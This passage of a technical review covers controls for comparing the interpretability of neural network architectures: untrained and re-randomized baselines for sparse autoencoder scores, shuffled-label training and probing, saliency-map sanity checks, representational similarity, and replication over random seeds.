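Heap and colleagues made the most detailed use of this control, in Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of each trained model and of four altered versions. The versions differ in their layers' weights and in their token *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input to the first layer.

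| Version | Weights in the layers | Token embeddings | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original initialization | Random, from before training | Random, from before training | The architecture and its starting scale |
| Re-randomized | New random values with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | New random values, chosen the same way | The architecture and its trained scale |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | As above | Trained | The trained scale and learned similarities between words |
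| Noise embeddings | Trained | A new random list each time a token appears | The learned weights, but no link between a token and its embedding |

Besides having learned nothing, a network at its original initialization may have much larger or smaller weights than the trained network. Scale matters because each layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream. If the weights are small, the token's own embedding dominates the stream even in late layers, so single words stay easy to detect, whereas if the weights are large, the layers' outputs can obscure the embedding.

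Re-randomizing the weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones removes the difference in scale. Heap and colleagues found that the re-randomized versions were closer to the trained model on several measures than the original initialization was. The difference was clearest in the total size of the SAE's activations in larger models. They suspect scale is the reason but didn't test this separately.

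A network with random layers but trained embeddings still contains learned information, because training gives related words similar embeddings. Subtracting its score estimates what the trained layers contribute beyond the embeddings. To estimate the full effect of training, researchers have to randomize the embeddings too.

Unlike an untrained network, the version with noise embeddings keeps its trained layers. But a word such as "papers" gets a different random vector each time it appears, so the activations have no consistent relationship to the text. If features from this version scored well, the metric would give high scores to almost anything.

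*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several alternatives to a fully untrained network, including re-initializing a single block, rotating a layer's activations at random, and using a partly trained checkpoint. The rotation mixes a layer's information across its neurons, so it tests whether the original neurons have any special meaning, as do Mankash and colleagues' random mixtures of coordinates.

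For a weight-sparse network, researchers must also decide whether the untrained control should keep the learned pattern of connections. In Gao and colleagues' models, training determines which weights are nonzero as well as their values. Re-randomizing only the nonzero weights keeps the learned pattern. Placing the same number of nonzero weights at random positions removes that pattern too, so it is better for measuring everything that training contributed. If researchers used the first control for a sparse network and an ordinary initialization for a dense one, only the sparse network's baseline would contain learned structure.

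### Similar scores from different features

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B described each feature, then used the description to recognize the tokens that activated it (the fuzzing task). In Pythia-6.9B, the results for the trained model and the three random versions were almost indistinguishable, but the version with noise embeddings scored close to chance. The metric therefore detects a consistent relationship between text and activations that random networks can also have.

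In Pythia-70M, the random versions scored low relative to the trained model, but the gap narrowed as models grew. Scores rose with model size for every version except the one with noise embeddings. Each SAE's dictionary was a fixed multiple of the layer's width, so larger models had larger dictionaries. Heap and colleagues suggest that features in a larger dictionary are more specific and therefore easier to recognize. If so, part of the apparent improvement with model size comes from the larger dictionaries.

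The similarity between trained and random networks persisted when some of the SAEs were trained on ten times as much text and when the dictionary size varied. It also extends beyond Pythia. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that features from a randomly initialized GPT-2 could also get high detection scores, although those features did not recur across seeds.

The automated score was also insensitive to some obvious faults in the SAE. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues tried an SAE with only twice as many features as the layer had activations, and four active at a time. It reconstructed the activations much less accurately than the standard SAE, yet its features scored about as well. Training an SAE on 1 million tokens instead of 1 billion, however, sharply lowered its scores in later layers.

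What separated trained from random networks was the variety of tokens that activated each feature. The researchers took the passages that activated a feature most strongly and calculated *pₜ*, the share of the feature's total activation that fell on token *t*. They then calculated the entropy of these shares:

*H* = −Σₜ *pₜ* ln *pₜ*

A feature that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0. One with 80% of its activation on "Development" and 20% on "Authority" has an entropy of 0.50, and one with its activation spread equally over eight tokens has an entropy of 2.08.

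In the trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties of the text. In the random networks, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. Individual features fit this pattern. In the middle of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature fired on "trainers" whether the word meant sports coaches, training equipment or running shoes. In a re-randomized version, a feature in layer 24 fired on "tasks". A feature in layer 8 of the trained model fired on "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development.

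But entropy alone can't show that a feature is abstract, because a feature that fires on a random assortment of words has high entropy too. Features in the version with noise embeddings had consistently high entropy. A more informative test combines entropy with the description score. In the random networks, features that fired on a wider variety of tokens generally had less accurate descriptions. The trained network also contained features with both high entropy and accurate descriptions, which must have responded to something the different tokens had in common.

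A comparison of architectures could therefore report the share of features that pass thresholds on both measures. The thresholds would have to be the same for both networks. The number of passages would also have to match, because a larger sample can contain more distinct tokens and so allow a higher entropy. Both measures would still rely heavily on strong activations, so they could miss unrelated meanings that appear only in weak ones.

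### How random weights preserve sparse structure

Only a few of a language's many words and topics appear in any one passage, so the input to a language model is already sparse. Heap and colleagues used simple artificial data to show how this structure can survive random weights. Suppose *z* is a long list of features, nearly all of them zero, and a matrix *D* compresses it into a shorter list of activations:

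*x* = *Dz* + noise

A layer that multiplies *x* by a random matrix *W* produces

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z* + *W* × noise

The same rare features remain, and only their directions change, from the columns of *D* to the columns of *WD*. If "papers" added one direction to the input, it adds a different direction to the output, just as rarely. We can use an SAE to look for the new direction in the same way.

Real layers also have activation functions, so the researchers passed artificial data through a small two-layer network with random weights. In one example, three sparse features shared two dimensions. When plotted, the inputs formed arms along the three feature directions. The outputs also formed arms, but with fewer points between the arms, so the random network seemed to have made the data even sparser.

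They tested this in a larger experiment, with 512 features in 256 dimensions and about five features active at a time. They measured how few active features the SAE needed to reconstruct the data to a given accuracy. For comparison, they used Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread, which has no sparse features to find. The SAE needed far fewer active features for the sparse data than for the noise. Most of that difference disappeared after both had passed through a random network, which suggests that the network made its output fairly sparse regardless of the input. Word vectors trained on real text also became easier to reconstruct after passing through a random network.

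These experiments support two explanations. Random layers may preserve sparse structure already in the text, or they may create some of their own. Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more in a full transformer. The second possibility is more of a concern when comparing architectures, because two networks that read the same text receive the same structure from it, but the amount that random layers add could depend on their activation function and wiring.

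The SAE itself can also raise the score, because researchers train it even when the network underneath is random. To test the SAE's contribution, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a trained language model but kept part of the SAE at or near random values. In one version, each feature's output direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. These features had an average description score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE, but the 37-degree limit leaves a lot of room for learning. When the researchers froze the encoder, which determines when features fire, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. These baselines test the SAE, so they complement an untrained network but can't replace it.

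### Tests that untrained networks fail

Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on one-layer transformers in which automated scores clearly separated trained networks from random ones. The random network in that work also had many single-word features, but its other features fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or LaTeX, and the researchers couldn't make sense of them. The clear separation in one-layer transformers is consistent with the larger gap in the smallest Pythia models.

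They also cite a study of transformers trained on chess games, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They argue that this is because meaning and rarity often coincide in language. For example, "serendipitous" is a rare word, and detecting it is already informative. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces, need not be rare. It also depends on where the pieces are after many moves, so no single token is enough to identify it.

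The strongest contrary evidence comes from Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*. They don't use an SAE. Instead, they feed a model one token at a time and record only whether each coordinate of the residual stream is positive or negative. They then test whether a coordinate's sign separates tokens that belong to a concept, such as animals, from the rest of the vocabulary. If a coordinate is positive for a share *p*⁺ of the concept's tokens and a share *p*⁻ of the others, its score is

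(1 + |*p*⁺ − *p*⁻|) / 2

A coordinate that is positive for 90% of animal words and 30% of other words scores 0.80. A coordinate unrelated to the concept scores about 0.5. A concept counts as discoverable if at least one coordinate scores 0.75 or more.

| Model | Score, trained | Score, untrained | Concepts found when untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
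| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

In the main experiments, the trained Qwen and Gemma models had discoverable coordinates for all 175 concepts, and Mistral had them for 168 of the 171 testable with its vocabulary. The untrained scores are above 0.5, but that probably means little, because with thousands of coordinates to choose from, some will fit any group of tokens by luck. In the trained models, random groups of 50 tokens could reach about 0.65.

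Nalagatla and colleagues also searched for concepts without choosing them in advance. From 200 attempts on each untrained model, they got one result in total, a Mistral feature that grouped "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding". They used only one random seed, so the 11 Mistral concepts could be specific to that run. Still, the gap between 0 and 175 in the other two models is too large to attribute to the seed.

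These results differ from those on Pythia because the metrics measure different things. Size doesn't explain the difference, since both studies included models with about 7 billion parameters. The fuzzing task requires only that a description predict where a feature fires, so "the word 'tasks'" is a good description of a feature that fires on "tasks". The concept test requires dozens of different words with a related meaning to share a sign. With random embeddings, "dog" has no more in common with "cat" than with "Tuesday", so an untrained network has almost no way to pass.

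The search methods differ too. An SAE can learn a new direction for each common word, whereas Nalagatla and colleagues read the network's existing coordinates. A random network could contain a direction that an SAE would find but that no single coordinate represents.

Running the concept test on the re-randomized networks with trained embeddings would help separate these explanations. In the trained models, at least 163 concepts could be discovered from the embeddings alone. Random layers might preserve many of them. A network with those layers could then pass the concept test too, and researchers who kept the trained embeddings would get a much higher baseline than those who didn't.

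### Untrained networks can be more alike than trained ones

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models from several families and compared how the models' activations arranged the problems. Contrary to what one might expect, the models were more similar to one another with random, untrained weights than after training.

Their main measure was centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let *X* and *Y* hold two networks' activations, with one row for each problem and each column shifted to average zero. Then

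CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two networks arrange the problems identically, apart from rotation and overall scale. It can compare networks of different widths, because it never has to match one network's neurons with the other's.

The average similarity was 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. A second measure, based on which problems were each other's nearest neighbors, gave 0.592 and 0.435 respectively. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from features they share by design, such as the residual stream and the rule that a token can only use information from earlier text, and that training then makes the models less similar.

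The size of that gap is uncertain, because elsewhere in the same study trained models had average similarities of 0.83 on easy problems and 0.90 on hard ones, about as high as the figure for untrained models. The result seems to depend on which layers and problems are averaged.

Training can also make networks more alike. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained 25 copies of GPT-2 Small, five on each of five kinds of text. Untrained copies had an average CKA of 0.67, compared with 0.90 for copies trained on children's stories and 0.69 for copies trained on assembly code. The copies in each group shared an architecture and a training set, whereas the models that Usama and Chang studied had learned from different data. Training on the same text would plausibly change networks in similar ways, while training on different text would not.

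Networks that represent very little can easily have similar activations, so high similarity isn't always a good sign either. In Parra's experiment, copies trained on machine code had a CKA of 0.86, but their activations varied in only about three directions.

Two networks can have similar activations because of shared wiring, so similarity doesn't show that they learned the same features. It also doesn't show that their untrained interpretability scores are equal, because CKA ignores rotation, while a score based on single neurons can change completely when the activations rotate. Researchers still have to measure the untrained score for each architecture.

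### A difference of differences

With a trained and an untrained score for each architecture, researchers can compare how much each one gained. Write *S* for a trained network's score and *S*⁰ for its untrained counterpart's. The comparison between architectures A and B is then a *difference of differences*:

(*S*_A − *S*⁰_A) − (*S*_B − *S*⁰_B)

Here is an invented example:

| Architecture | Trained | Untrained | Gain |
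|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

After training, A scores 0.05 higher than B. But training raised A's score by only 0.05 and B's by 0.15, so the difference of differences is −0.10. The data and architecture alone account for most of A's score. These results are evidence against the claim that A learns more interpretable features than B.

Parra used the same subtraction to test whether training on computer code makes a language model's activations better at predicting human brain activity. On one set of brain scans, the code-trained models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.069 with the real activity, compared with 0.064 for untrained copies and 0.122 for models trained on English stories. Relative to the untrained baseline, training on English added 0.057 and training on code added only 0.004.

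All of these models had the same architecture, so they shared a baseline. Subtracting it made the scores easier to interpret but could not change the gap between English and code. Each architecture has its own baseline, so subtraction can reverse the ranking when architectures are compared, as it does for A and B.

The subtraction also adds uncertainty. If each of the four scores has an independent standard error of 0.02, the difference between two of them has a standard error of 0.028, and the difference between two such differences has a standard error of 0.04. A result of −0.10 is then 2.5 standard errors from zero. An experiment that can reliably detect a gap between two trained networks may be too small to detect a gap between their gains.

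Having too few untrained copies can weaken the comparison. Parra had five English-trained models but only three untrained ones. Every English-trained model scored higher than every untrained one on that set of scans, yet the gain was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Untrained networks need no training compute, so researchers can usually include at least as many of them as trained ones. If the score depends on an SAE, however, each untrained network needs its own, which takes compute to train.

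### When subtraction misleads

Scores have a ceiling, which limits how much a network with a high baseline can gain. An AUROC can't exceed 1, and the practical limit is lower because the language model doing the scoring makes mistakes. Consider two more invented architectures:

| Architecture | Untrained | Trained | Points gained | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 50% |
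| D | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 40% |

D gained more points, but C gained a larger share of the possible gain. Neither scale is obviously correct, because a rise from 0.75 to 0.85 may not represent the same improvement in understanding as a rise from 0.85 to 0.95. In the earlier example, B gained more than A on both scales, with 43% of the possible gain against 25%. A conclusion is safer if it holds on both scales, and a plan written before the experiment should name the scale.

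Subtraction also assumes that the trained score is the untrained score plus whatever training added, but training may instead replace the old features. Suppose an untrained network has thousands of single-word features that score 0.80, and training turns them into features for grammar and subject matter that also score 0.80. The gain is zero even though all of these features have changed, so a zero gain on such a metric can't show that training had no effect. Something like this seems to have happened in Pythia-6.9B, where the automated scores of the trained and untrained networks hardly differed, but the trained network had features that were both varied and well described.

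The best remedy is a metric on which untrained networks score near zero. The concept test comes close to this for Qwen and Gemma, where it found no concepts before training. When both baselines are near zero, subtracting them hardly changes the comparison, and disagreements about scale matter less. A metric with high baselines can still help check that an SAE works, but it's a poor way to decide which architecture learned clearer features.

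Some of the untrained score may also be a real benefit of the design. If an architecture's wiring separates words into different units before training, later layers may be able to use that separation, and it also makes the trained network easier for people to read. Subtracting the untrained score removes this benefit along with any artifact. Reporting all four scores lets readers compare both how readable the trained networks are and how much of that readability each gained through training.

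Matching untrained networks on loss doesn't make them comparable in other ways. A model that spreads its predictions evenly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8, whatever its architecture. Researchers can instead match the trained networks on loss and then give each one an untrained counterpart with the same size, data and SAE settings. If they shrink one architecture to match the losses, its untrained counterpart has to be the smaller version too.

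For the same reason, some metrics can't be corrected by subtracting an untrained network's score. One common test of an SAE replaces a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how much the loss rises, as a fraction of the rise when the activations are set to zero. A random network's loss is very high whichever activations it uses, so, as Heap and colleagues point out, the measure makes sense only for the trained model.

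Circuit size is a borderline case. An untrained network can't do the task, so it contains no real circuit for it. But a search that can remove any combination of parts may still find a subset that reaches the target loss, as Drori's search did for a rule the model had never learned. Running the search on untrained versions of both architectures would show how easily it can construct a circuit in each. If it regularly finds small circuits in one untrained architecture and none in the other, then small circuits in the trained version of the first are weak evidence that its design made the computation simpler.

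## Training and probing on shuffled labels

An untrained network shows how much of an interpretability score is present before training, but training can change a network even when the labels are random. A large network can still memorize which label goes with which photograph, and its units may become easier or harder to describe as it does. Subtracting an untrained network's score doesn't remove this effect.

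Researchers use shuffled labels in two controls. In *shuffled-label training*, the whole network learns from labels that have no link to the inputs. This tests whether a score depends on the task the network learned. In *shuffled-label probing*, the network trains normally, and only the probe that reads its activations learns from shuffled labels. This tests whether a probe could succeed without the concept it is supposed to detect.

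### Networks that memorize random labels

In shuffled-label training, researchers permute the training labels, so each class keeps the same number of examples but the labels are unrelated to the examples' content. They train the network until it gets nearly all of these labels right, then score its units for interpretability as usual. If the score is as high as with correct labels, it can't be evidence that the network learned concepts for its task. It must come from the inputs, the architecture, the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights) or memorization.

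The control is possible because of a finding by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one:

| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
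|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

The networks did no better on new photographs than the 10% expected from guessing, so they had learned nothing that applied to them. They fitted the random labels with the same settings as the real ones, and training took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network got 95.2% of about a million random labels right.

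Zhang and colleagues wanted to know why networks generalize, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats their result as evidence against the idea that networks generalize merely because they are too simple to memorize. The result also matters for interpretability, because a unit in a network that only memorizes can still be easy to describe. Suppose a unit helps the network remember four photographs of red trucks that all happen to be labeled "frog". The description "red trucks" may predict the unit's activity well, even though the network never learned trucks as a category. Scoring units on new photographs reduces this artifact, since a unit tied to particular images may not fire on other red trucks.

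### What random labels teach

A network trained on random labels still learns structure from its inputs. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, proved for idealized inputs that such training aligns the first layer's weights with the data, so that the main directions in which the weights vary match those in which the inputs vary. They saw the same alignment on CIFAR-10 with both random and real labels, presumably because a patch of a few pixels reveals little about the label. A neat first-layer filter may therefore reflect only the statistics of the inputs, not the task.

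Deeper layers depend more on the labels. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) compares training on real and random labels in a fully connected, a convolutional and a recurrent network. With real labels, the inner layers' weight matrices had low rank, meaning they had few independent directions. With random labels the rank was much higher, perhaps because random classes lack the shared structure of real ones. Alignment between the inner layers appeared early in training on random labels and then disappeared, so a score could depend on when researchers stop training.

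Memorizing random labels can also make a network's hidden layer less useful for classification than an untrained one. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) studied networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained some networks on random labels and left the hidden layers of others at their random starting weights. They then trained a new classifier on each hidden layer to recognize the real digits. The classifiers consistently did better with the untrained layers, although the gap shrank in larger networks.

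The shuffled-label score can fall below the untrained score. If a network scores 0.80 after normal training, 0.60 untrained and 0.50 after training on shuffled labels, its gain is 0.20 over the untrained control and 0.30 over the shuffled-label control. The extra 0.10 reflects damage from memorizing the shuffled labels, so a large gap between real and shuffled labels doesn't by itself show that an architecture learns clear features.

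### Why training accuracy has to match

Architectures memorize at different speeds, and some never fully memorize their labels. Zhang and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, weight decay stopped AlexNet from fitting random labels, but not Inception or the fully connected networks. The recurrent network in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* never fitted its random labels perfectly. Stopping every network after the same number of epochs can therefore mean comparing one that has finished memorizing with one that has barely started.

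In this invented example, both architectures score 0.80 with real labels:

| Architecture | Epochs on shuffled labels | Training accuracy | Score | Gap to real labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 99% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| B | 50 | 40% | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| B | 200 | 99% | 0.50 | 0.30 |

After 50 epochs, A's score seems to depend twice as much on the task as B's. The difference disappears once B has memorized as much as A, but B needs four times as many epochs to do so. Researchers should therefore also report the intermediate scores, in case the longer training itself affects the results.

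An architecture with few usable weights may never reach 99% training accuracy on shuffled labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a suitably built two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can fit any labels on *n* examples of *d* numbers each, which comes to 21,000 weights for 10,000 images of 1,000 pixels. But training may not find that solution, and a very sparse network may have fewer nonzero weights than that. Researchers can shrink the training set until both architectures can memorize it, then use the same smaller set for the runs with real labels.

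Matching accuracy does not remove every difference between networks trained on real and random labels. *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) reports that the two can reach a similar loss, but networks trained on real labels separate the classes more widely, while those trained on random labels rely on larger weights. Larger weights can produce larger activations, so a fixed cutoff for "firing" would treat the two networks differently. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, found that networks have one way to learn but many ways to memorize, so a single permutation of the labels is an unreliable baseline.

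### The saliency-map test

A *saliency map* marks the pixels that mattered most to a network's decision about an image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used shuffled-label training to test several methods of making these maps. They trained networks on MNIST and on a similar set of clothing images, once with correct labels and once with shuffled labels, until training accuracy passed 95%. They then measured how similarly the two networks' maps ranked the pixels of the same test images. If a map explains how a network recognizes a 0, it should look different for a network that was trained on shuffled labels and so never learned to recognize one.

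Maps based on the plain gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes, passed the test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the decision back to the pixels, failed because its maps still marked most of the digit as positive evidence in a network trained on shuffled labels. Integrated gradients roughly multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. Shuffling changed the signs in its maps, but the digit remained visible because the background pixels are zero, and a viewer could easily mistake such a map for a real explanation.

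The test compares explanation methods on a fixed architecture, so a comparison of architectures would need to fix the method instead. Adebayo and colleagues also found that with a single convolutional layer, several of the methods behaved like edge detectors, which outline objects without any training. A convolutional architecture could therefore produce readable maps regardless of the labels it was trained on.

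The test's results became less conclusive when Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, that they depend on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so even a good method might highlight the digit for any network. They placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on this task because it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for an untrained one. They tested only randomized weights, but their objection applies equally to shuffled labels.

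*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) found that uninformative maps, whose pixels are unrelated to one another, easily score well on weight-randomization checks, and concluded that such checks can't rank explanation methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats both the weight and label checks as necessary but not sufficient. Researchers still use them as a minimum requirement. For example, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams report in *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) that explanations from their new image classifier pass the weight check. *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) extends the label check to methods that also estimate their own uncertainty, which should be higher after training on random labels.

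If one architecture's score falls further than another's after shuffling, its score depends more on the labels, but its features aren't necessarily clearer. Tasks like the paired photographs help because researchers know in advance what the network should use.

No published study appears to have used shuffled-label training to compare the interpretability of architectures. Zhang and colleagues compared architectures but measured only how well they fitted and generalized, and Maennel and colleagues trained several architectures but did not score how understandable their units were. It is unknown whether the advantages reported for sparse networks or experts would remain under this control.

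### Shuffling the next token

Shuffling an image classifier's labels leaves its images unchanged, but a language model's labels are the next tokens of the text it reads, so shuffling the tokens of the corpus also scrambles the inputs. In "the cat slept", for example, "cat" is both the correct answer after "the" and the next input. If the score falls, the cause could be the lost task or the lost structure in the text.

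Researchers can avoid this by storing the targets separately and shuffling only those:

| What researchers shuffle | Input text | What the network can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token in the corpus | Scrambled | Token frequencies | The inputs no longer resemble text |
| Targets across all positions | Intact | Token frequencies, then individual targets by memorizing | Only a small corpus is possible to memorize |
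| Targets among positions with the same current token | Intact | Which tokens tend to follow which | Tokens that occur once keep their real target |
| One random target for each token | Intact | A lookup table | It rewards single-word features |
| Labels of a later classification task | Intact | Memorized labels | Everything learned in pretraining remains |

Shuffling targets across all positions is closest to the image experiments, but memorizing the shuffled targets takes a lot of capacity. If each target carries 10 bits, memorizing a million positions requires 10 million bits. A network trained for one pass over a large corpus would learn little beyond the token frequencies.

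Shuffling targets only among positions with the same current token is probably more useful for large models. Suppose "bank" precedes "account" in one passage and "of" in another. The shuffle may swap those two targets, but it never gives "bank" a target that didn't follow it somewhere in the corpus. The network can still learn common pairs, but the rest of the passage no longer helps it predict. Two architectures can then be trained to the same held-out loss on these targets without memorizing anything. If an interpretability score is as high as with the real targets, it doesn't depend on learning to use longer context.

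A fixed one-to-one renaming of the targets cannot replace shuffling, because it preserves the link between text and target. If "cat" always becomes "seven" and "slept" always becomes "blue", the network can learn ordinary next-token prediction and rename its answers.

### Shuffling only the probe's labels

A probe can also succeed by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Such a probe might label "dog" a noun because ELMo represents nouns as a group, or because the probe memorized the label for that word.

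To measure the second ability, they built a *control task*. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag from the same 45 parts of speech and keeps it wherever it appears. "Dog" might always be a preposition. Nothing about grammar helps with this task, so the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

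A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was barely more accurate on parts of speech but could memorize far more. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 neurons raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered part-of-speech accuracy by 0.1 points.

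Selectivity can rank two architectures differently from accuracy. Suppose researchers test the same linear probe on 1,000 words from each of two invented networks:

| Architecture | Correct, real tags | Correct, random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 960 (96%) | 780 (78%) | 18 points |
| B | 940 (94%) | 620 (62%) | 32 points |

A's accuracy is 2 points higher, but its selectivity is 14 points lower. Its activations make individual words easier to recognize, so its probe may be relying on memorized tags. Hewitt and Liang found the same pattern between two layers of ELMo. The first layer had slightly higher accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

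This doesn't prove that B represents grammar better, since A's probe could have memorized the tags even if it didn't need to. A more direct test uses words such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb, because a probe that has memorized one tag per word can't get both uses right. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for leaving out this ambiguity, since they always give "love" the same random tag.

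Selectivity also reflects both the probe's abilities and the network's. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when researchers replaced a trained model with a random one, so control accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. A report on two architectures should therefore give the task and control accuracies as well as the difference between them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how few bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure accounts for the effort of extracting a concept and doesn't require tuning the probe for selectivity. But selectivity remains in use, and Barez and colleagues present it as a baseline for probes.

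### Choosing what to permute

Giving each example its own random label is a different test from giving each word a random label. A probe can memorize the random labels of its training examples, but they don't help it predict the labels of new examples, so held-out accuracy falls to chance even for a very large probe. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026) reports that probes of an image-generating model fitted permuted labels on the training set but failed to reproduce the original results on held-out data. Shuffling labels by example can show that a result came from luck or from a leak between training and test data, but it doesn't detect memorization that carries over to the test set, such as when a probe memorizes each word's tag.

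Passing a shuffled-label control doesn't show which model is better. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) probed two models of brain recordings for Alzheimer's disease. The probes scored 0.836 and 0.860 with the real diagnoses, and averaged 0.503 and 0.507 over 100 permutations of the diagnoses. Both results had a *p*-value of 0.0099, or 1/101, the smallest that 100 permutations allow. The study concludes only that each probe depends on the diagnoses. For one of the models, the study gave all of a participant's recordings the same shuffled diagnosis, because shuffling each recording separately would have removed any advantage the probe gets from recognizing individuals.

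The choice also matters for experts, because a router can raise an expert's F1 just by sending it mostly positive examples. Permuting labels across all the data removes this imbalance from the control. Researchers can keep the imbalance, and so measure how much the router contributes, by permuting labels only among the tokens that reached the expert. They also need to repeat the whole search with shuffled labels, including the choice of neurons and of the best expert, so that the control has the same chance of scoring high by luck.

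Linear probes can predict where a place is from a language model's activations for its name, which some researchers take as evidence of an internal map. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested a rival explanation by asking how much of this success could be explained by *static word vectors*, fixed lists of numbers that record which words tend to occur together. He fitted a linear map from these vectors to the activations, subtracted the map's predictions, and trained a new probe on the remainder. As a control, he shuffled the word vectors rather than the labels.

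For Llama-2-7B, the share of variation in latitude and longitude that the probe explained (*R*²) fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39 after the subtraction. Subtracting any vectors might have caused this drop, so Barenholtz repeated the subtraction with each vector assigned to the wrong place, such as Nairobi's vector to Paris. The probe then worked almost as well as it had before any subtraction, so the original drop depended on matching each place with its own word associations.

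This null could help compare architectures because it uses the same static vectors for both. If one network's probes score higher but the advantage disappears when researchers subtract the word associations, the advantage came from making those associations easier to read. If the advantage remains, and the wrongly assigned vectors don't change either network's scores, simple word associations are unlikely to explain it.

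## Repeating the comparison over random seeds

Two networks with the same architecture, data and training settings can get different interpretability scores because they started from different random weights. If researchers train one model of each architecture and rate thousands of neurons in both, they can measure the gap between those two models precisely and still not know whether the architecture caused it. Training each architecture several times with different seeds shows how large a gap can arise by chance.

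### Why the model counts, not the neuron

A claim that one architecture has clearer neurons than another is about all the models that researchers could train with each design, so the sample size is the number of trained models. The neurons in a single model aren't independent examples of its design, because they developed together from the same starting weights and the same sequence of training data. A lucky run may make many of them clearer at once. Similarly, testing 500 pupils from one class taught with a new method reveals a lot about that class, but it can't separate the effect of the method from that of the teacher. Statisticians use the term *pseudoreplication* for the mistake of treating such related measurements as independent.

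Rating more neurons is the right approach for a narrower question, such as which of two released models has more clear neurons. The seed doesn't matter there, because the question is only about those two sets of weights.

Several kinds of randomness affect a score, and they call for different kinds of repetition:

| Source | What varies | How to average over it |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | The starting weights | Train more models |
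| Data order | When the model sees each example | Train more models |
| SAE or mask training | Which features or circuit parts the tool finds | Rerun the tool on each model |
| Sampling of units | Which neurons or features get a score | Score more units |
| Judge | The rater's decisions and the examples shown | Use more judges and more draws of examples |

Papers use the word "seed" for all of these. Drori, for instance, ran a circuit search 100 times on the same trained model. A paper that reports results over five seeds needs to state what the seed controlled.

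### The variance of a difference

Suppose researchers train *S* models of each architecture and score *U* randomly chosen units in each. Let σ(seed) be the standard deviation of the models' true scores across seeds, and σ(unit) the standard deviation of unit scores within a model. One model's measured score then has a variance of σ²(seed) + σ²(unit)/*U*. Averaging over *S* models divides this by *S*, and subtracting one architecture's average from the other's doubles it:

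variance of the difference = 2σ²(seed)/*S* + 2σ²(unit)/(*S* · *U*)

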